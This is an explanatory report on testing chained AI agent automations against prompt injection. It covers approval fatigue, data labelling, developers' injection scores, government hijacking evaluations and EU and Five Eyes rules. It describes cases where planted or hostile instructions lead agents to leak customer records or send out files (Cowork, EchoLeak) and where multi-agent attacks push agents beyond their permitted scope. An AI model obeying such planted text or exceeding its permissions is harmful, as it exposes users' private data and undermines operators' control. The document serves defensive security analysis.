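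Frequent or unclear approval prompts can make users' review less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

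Information-flow control could reduce the number of approval prompts and make each one more informative. In the example with Priya and Marco, Alex could see a warning that the reply may reveal Priya's figures to Marco, which is much easier to judge than a general request to send an email. But somebody has to write the policies that approve harmless actions automatically.

Users may not be the right people to write permission rules. In the same experiment, participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points fewer excessive actions than those who decided case by case. Only 16 people in the initial sample wrote rules, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 40 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result does not support the idea that user-written rules would solve approval fatigue. Willison, who has worked in application security for two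 decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies.

### Connectors that lose the labels

Policies also depend on accurate labels, which most connectors were not built to provide. To add a connector to Microsoft's experimental labelling software, a developer has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. A company with 20 connectors might have to repeat this for a hundred tools or more.

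A missing label can remove the protection without warning. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says its software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the support inbox, a stranger's email would count as trusted. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled data as untrusted, which would be safer but would make agents stop or ask for approval more often.

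Labels can also be too broad. GitHub's connector, which can now add labels to its results, marks everything from a private project as trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's email into a private project, the connector would label the email as trusted when an agent read it there, so the defence itself would cause content laundering. Software can also make the opposite mistake by treating everything in a run as untrusted after the agent reads one untrusted item, which can block harmless actions.

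Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that programmers use by typing commands, also supports it experimentally, but only for selected tools in GitHub's connector. Programmers have to turn on the protection in each product.

People who build automations by filling in forms cannot be expected to write label functions, so their platform would have to supply the labels and sensible default policies. A no-code platform can readily do this because it already passes values between steps and has a record of which connector each value came from.

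## Who tests the composed system

A platform that supplied labels and policies could not tell whether they worked in each customer's automation. That requires testing the whole chain, and for most office automations, few rules specify who should do it.

### Six parties and one support desk

At least six kinds of organisation may test some part of a chain like the support desk described earlier.

| Party | What it typically tests | What it would miss in the support desk |
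|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether the model resists planted instructions in the developer's own scenarios | Which records model B can look up and who receives the reply |
| Platform vendor | Whether workflows run as drawn and the platform's own safeguards work | What one customer's instructions, connectors and data do together |
| Connector maker | Whether a valid token fetches the right record and an invalid one fetches nothing | Who wrote the text that led to the lookup |
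| The company that assembles the chain | Whether ordinary customers get good replies | Hostile emails, unless somebody thinks of including them |
| Outside researchers | Products they can buy and replicas they build | Private automations, unless the company invites them in |
| Public bodies | Leading models in simulated workplaces | Any particular company's system |

Only the company can test the chain with its real connectors, permissions and instructions. It could start by inventing two customers, writing to the desk as one of them and asking for the other's details. If anything from the second customer's record appears in the outgoing mail, the desk has failed the test. This test takes no skill in attacking models, and it would have caught the leak in the original example, where the stranger got the information just by asking for it.

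When n independent attempted attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n, or roughly 3% after a hundred attempts. An attacker may also try something the tester did not.

Testing takes much less work if a check outside the model enforces the rule. For example, if the lookup connector should return only the record that belongs to the verified login, a tester can ask the connector directly for someone else's record. Ordinary software gives the same answer to the same request, so a few requests are enough to test each route to the data, even if a stranger's email could persuade the model to ask for the wrong record.

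Either result can go out of date without anyone noticing if the developer replaces the model, the platform changes a default, or a colleague adds a connector.

### What developers' injection tests cover

Model developers do the most systematic testing, and they publish much of it in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection and whether people could misuse the model as a coding agent or as a computer-use agent, which operates a computer through its screen. In a later card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

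OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, which reach the model through a tool. According to TechRepublic, in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker generated and on an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. The two sets contain different attacks, so the gap does not measure exactly how much harder indirect injection is to resist. But business automations mostly handle the kinds of material used in the indirect tests (emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses), so the higher figure is the relevant one for them.

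Neither figure applies well to the support desk. The stranger's words can reach model B as a user's request. They don't have to override anything, because answering requests is model B's job. Model B could therefore score perfectly on both of OpenAI's tests and still send the wrong customer's record.

The instructions given to a model also affect its results. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, than through the programming interface without a system prompt, because claude.ai's system prompt includes safety instructions. Those instructions also helped Mythos 5.1. A company that connects its automation through the programming interface has only the safety instructions that it or its platform writes. These results concern harmful requests from users, not planted instructions, but they show why a score for a developer's own product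 may not apply to a customer's product.

Tests of a single agent miss some kinds of attack. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* lists 14 routes of attack on a system of several agents. Seven depend on messages between agents or on manipulating the orchestrator, so they don't exist when a tester examines one model alone. In the system the study tested, four of the six agents could be made to take at least one action outside their permitted scope, even though their system prompts contained rules against it.

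Developers also assemble products of their own, and outsiders have found flaws in them. Early in 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files, send out private data. VentureBeat reports that the data left through Anthropic's own web domain, which was on the product's list of permitted addresses. EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft's lists of permitted sites. The Cowork attack worked with both a small Claude model and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

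The developers do not claim that their scores prove a chained system is safe. OpenAI's indirect figures describe results in its own test environments, not the chance of a breach at a customer. In September 2026 the company added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution concerns alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, but it applies at least as strongly to a chain that the developer has never seen.

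### Government tests of hijacked agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has studied how to make injection tests more realistic. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes experiments on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The lessons about method still apply, although the model is long out of date.

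The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised an exercise in which testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings. A developer who had tested only known attacks would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of about seven.

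CAISI also repeated attacks, because a model may respond differently to the same input each time. For five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when each attack had 25 attempts. About a fifth of the combinations of task and attack failed on all 25 attempts, while others needed only a few more tries. The chance of success must have varied between combinations, since a uniform 57% chance would have made nearly all of them succeed within 25 attempts.

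An average also hides how serious the successful attacks are. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an unknown address to stealing and deleting a user's largest files, then demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, and a company testing its support desk should do the same, because an agent that can be talked into a rude reply is a much smaller problem than one that gives out customer records.

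CAISI later helped to analyse the large public competition described earlier. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. For a chain built from several models, attacks that have beaten the strongest model are therefore a demanding test of the others, while a test set of attacks that have beaten only weak models would give false reassurance.

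In all these tests, agents worked in settings the testers had built. Simulations can miss what matters in a real chain, as the GitInject tests showed. A company could use CAISI's methods on its own system, and CAISI has published its additions to AgentDojo, but somebody at the company would need the programming skills to adapt them.

### Models, systems and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of an assembled AI system, but it covers few office automations. It treats general-purpose models, such as the GPT and Claude models, separately from the AI systems built with them. Model developers must document their models and give businesses the information they need to build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. These duties apply to the model, so a developer can meet them without examining any customer's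 chain.

Most of the duties for systems depend on whether a business is a provider or a deployer. Under the definition quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a provider that builds on a model, often somebody else's.

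If a system is high-risk, its provider must manage its risks, test it before release and make it resistant to outsiders who try to change its behaviour. That last duty covers prompt injection and applies to the assembled system. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and arrange for competent people to oversee it, but does not have to repeat the provider's tests.

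According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives that article of the Act as amended in July 2026, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company that builds the support desk on a no-code platform for its own use may already be a provider, since the definition does not require anyone to write code. This adds little work because the desk is not high-risk. But if an employee copies the workflow and has it rank job applicants, its new purpose is on the high-risk list, and the company takes on the full duties of a high-risk provider, possibly without anyone noticing that changing a prompt and a form had legal consequences.

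When a new provider takes over under Article 25, the original provider, here the platform's vendor, must normally cooperate closely and supply the necessary information, according to Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can put that in its terms of use, and the customer would then have to test a system whose inner workings it cannot see.

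It is harder to say whether a new connector counts as a substantial modification under the Act. A change counts if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A vendor that planned from the start for customers to add connectors to its high-risk agent could argue that a new one does not count. If that argument held, the customer would remain a deployer, and nobody would have a clear duty to test that combination before the customer used it.

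### When the rules apply, and to which automations

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to take effect in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, lists the other dates that changed.

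| Date | What starts to apply | Relevance to office automations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General transparency duties | The support desk must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, and marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August | Mostly a matter for the makers of the generating software |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and essential services | An automation that ranks job applicants |
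| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Rarely any |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models. In December 2026, the law therefore requires tests of some models but not yet of high-risk systems.

Even after 2027, most office automations will fall outside the high-risk rules, because those rules depend mainly on what a system is for, not on what it can access. Answering customers' questions, booking travel and sorting IT tickets are not on the list of high-risk uses. A support desk with access to the whole customer database is in the same class as one that can only send a link to the opening hours. The agents that Tenable and Zenity built would probably not have counted as high-risk.

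This makes sense for the harms the Act was mainly written to address, such as an unfair decision about a job or a loan, but a composition failure depends more on permissions. The lethal trifecta would be a better guide to which automations need a security test, but it describes so many ordinary ones that a law based on it would burden almost every business that connects a model to its email.

European data protection law partly fills the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it in proportion to the risk and, where appropriate, to test their security measures regularly. The company running the support desk has this duty whether the leak begins in a model, a connector or the link between them. But the regulation does not specify what a test should include, and a company unaware of prompt injection is unlikely to test for it.

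### The Five Eyes guidance

The clearest official call to test the whole system comes from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced their joint guidance on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that security risks often emerge from interactions between components, and that "traditional component-level analysis is insufficient". It recommends STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson teaches, and a related method for investigating incidents.

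The guidance divides the work among the developers of agents, the vendors who sell them and the organisations that operate them. It advises developers and vendors to attack their systems in isolated test environments, including with several agents at once, and to repeat evaluations with different tools, degrees of autonomy and neighbouring agents. Vendors and operators should identify likely threats before deployment, then carry out regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. They should also arrange regular outside reviews of systems with powerful permissions. The company with the support desk is an operator, so under the guidance it should test the assembled chain.

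In one of its scenarios, which resembles the support desk, an agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives it broad access without a careful review. The system checks permissions only when it starts, not for each request, so an attacker who takes over the scheduling component can use the agent to reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A test of the original agent could not have found this route, because the scheduling component had not yet been added.

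The guidance is not binding. It describes itself as general material, not legal advice, and sets no pass mark. It makes more than 100 recommendations, some involving cryptographic proof of an agent's identity, so it suits a bank or a government department better than a firm with one part-time IT administrator.

The agencies also acknowledge that existing evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and can leave gaps that make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A support desk with customer records would struggle to meet that condition, as would most of the agents in the earlier cases.

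### Other public guidance on agents

NIST has started several agent projects, all voluntary for private companies. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agent systems. The next month, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promised voluntary guidelines, research on how agents identify themselves to one another, and security evaluations that would help buyers compare products.

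A more detailed project would adapt NIST's main catalogue of security controls to AI through versions called overlays. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems with several agents, which could deal directly with composition. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that work on agent overlays had begun. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed. Its title follows an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, so an overlay could eventually matter more to them than to private companies.

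On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms make test results easier to compare, but a classification does not require anyone to run tests.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. Its definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, which is reasonable for the document's main subject, models that escape control during training and evaluation. But this also excludes some composition failures, such as a support desk sending out a record because a stranger asked, even though nobody at the company wanted that to happen.

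Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is closer to what the support desk needs. It recommends that organisations deploying agents test complete workflows before release, check whether the agents use tools correctly and follow policy, and test several agents together as well as individually. The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

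OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common website security flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, insecure messages between agents, and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. Several of these risks can appear only in a connected system, so testing for every item would require testing the chain. The list also includes advice on reducing the risks, mainly for people who build and secure agents, but nobody is required to follow it. Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations use OWASP's work as a starting point for considering likely threats.

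### Why combinations rarely appear in vulnerability registers

Companies learn about many software flaws from the CVE list, the main public register. It includes EchoLeak and ServiceNow's impersonation flaw. An entry identifies a product, usually with the affected versions, and describes the flaw. Security software can compare the list with what a company has installed and warn of a match.

A dangerous combination does not fit this format. The leak in the support desk comes from one company's choice of models, connectors and permissions, so no product's version number could identify it. An entry for any one part would alarm thousands of customers who use that part safely, and they would have no patch to install.

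Settings cause a similar problem. A vendor that takes part in the programme usually makes the first decision on whether a report about its own product describes a vulnerability. ServiceNow told AppOmni that its agents were behaving as intended, so there was no vulnerability to register. Google reportedly took a similar view of the instructions hidden in pictures. Researchers can dispute such decisions. The vendor has a fair point when customers chose the setting themselves, but a weaker one when it was the default.

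The EchoLeak flaw was easier to register because Microsoft owned the filter, the browser page and the assistant, accepted that it had to repair them, and could describe the flaw as a fault in one product. If a customer had built the same chain from three suppliers' parts, each supplier might have said, correctly, that its own part worked as promised.

A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a combination is safe. A company that relies on alerts from the register will hear about ServiceNow's impersonation flaw but not about agents that recruit one another. Databases of AI incidents, such as the OECD's, can record harm without attributing it to a particular product, but they depend largely on public reports. Catalogues of attack techniques may suit combinations better, since they can describe a pattern without naming a product. Each company still has to work out whether its own chain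 fits the pattern.

### Vendors, deployers or independent testers

Platform vendors are the most obvious choice to take on more responsibility, because they choose the defaults. A safer default, such as the built-in controls in some AI actions on GitHub, reaches every customer at once, including those who never read the documentation. Vendors can also test the templates they publish and the connectors that customers most often use together. The number of possible combinations grows too fast for anyone to test them all, but testing this small fraction would cover a large share of real automations.

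However, a vendor cannot know what each customer's data means. The platform cannot tell whether an address outside the company belongs to a customer, a supplier or a thief. Strict defaults also break useful automations, and customers may switch those defaults off. If the law made vendors liable for every combination, they might disclaim risky uses in their contracts, much as Article 25 already allows, without making the product safer. It seems fairer to hold vendors liable for unsafe defaults and for their own templates, since they control both.

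Deployers know how their systems are connected. Only the company running the support desk can say that a customer may see their own record and nobody else's, and only it knows when an employee has added a connector. It also benefits from the automation and has a duty to protect its customers' data. The test with two invented customers takes little work, so the company has no good excuse for skipping it.

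Many deployers lack the skill to go beyond that basic test, especially on no-code platforms. VentureBeat quotes Willison's view that it isn't fair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to watch for signs of prompt injection. Cost is another obstacle. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of responses to CAISI's questions, notes that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. A rule that required every deployer to hire professional testers could push small businesses towards the largest vendors or lead them to ignore the rule.

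Independent security companies and academic researchers found most of the flaws in the earlier cases, often in products that the vendors had already tested. They have less reason than a vendor to accept a reassuring result, and they can follow an attack across several companies' products.

Outside testers choose their own targets. Many sell security products, so they look for flaws that will attract attention in widely used software, and they have little reason to test an ordinary company's invoice workflow. They also need permission to test a private system, and even an invited test can end in a dispute over what the rules allowed, as Cathedral's did with Anthropic. Their results describe the chain only as it was on the day they tested it.

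Independent testers could reach more of these automations by supplying tests for others to run. CAISI receives data from the red-teaming competition, including the attack strategies that contestants submitted. A public body could turn such material into a set of tests. Platforms could then run the tests on a customer's workflow, using invented records, before it goes live. The customer would only need to specify who may receive which data. The public body would have to control who could read the attacks, because publishing them would also help criminals. It would also have to update the tests regularly, because a fixed set would gradually lose its value as developers trained their models to resist it.
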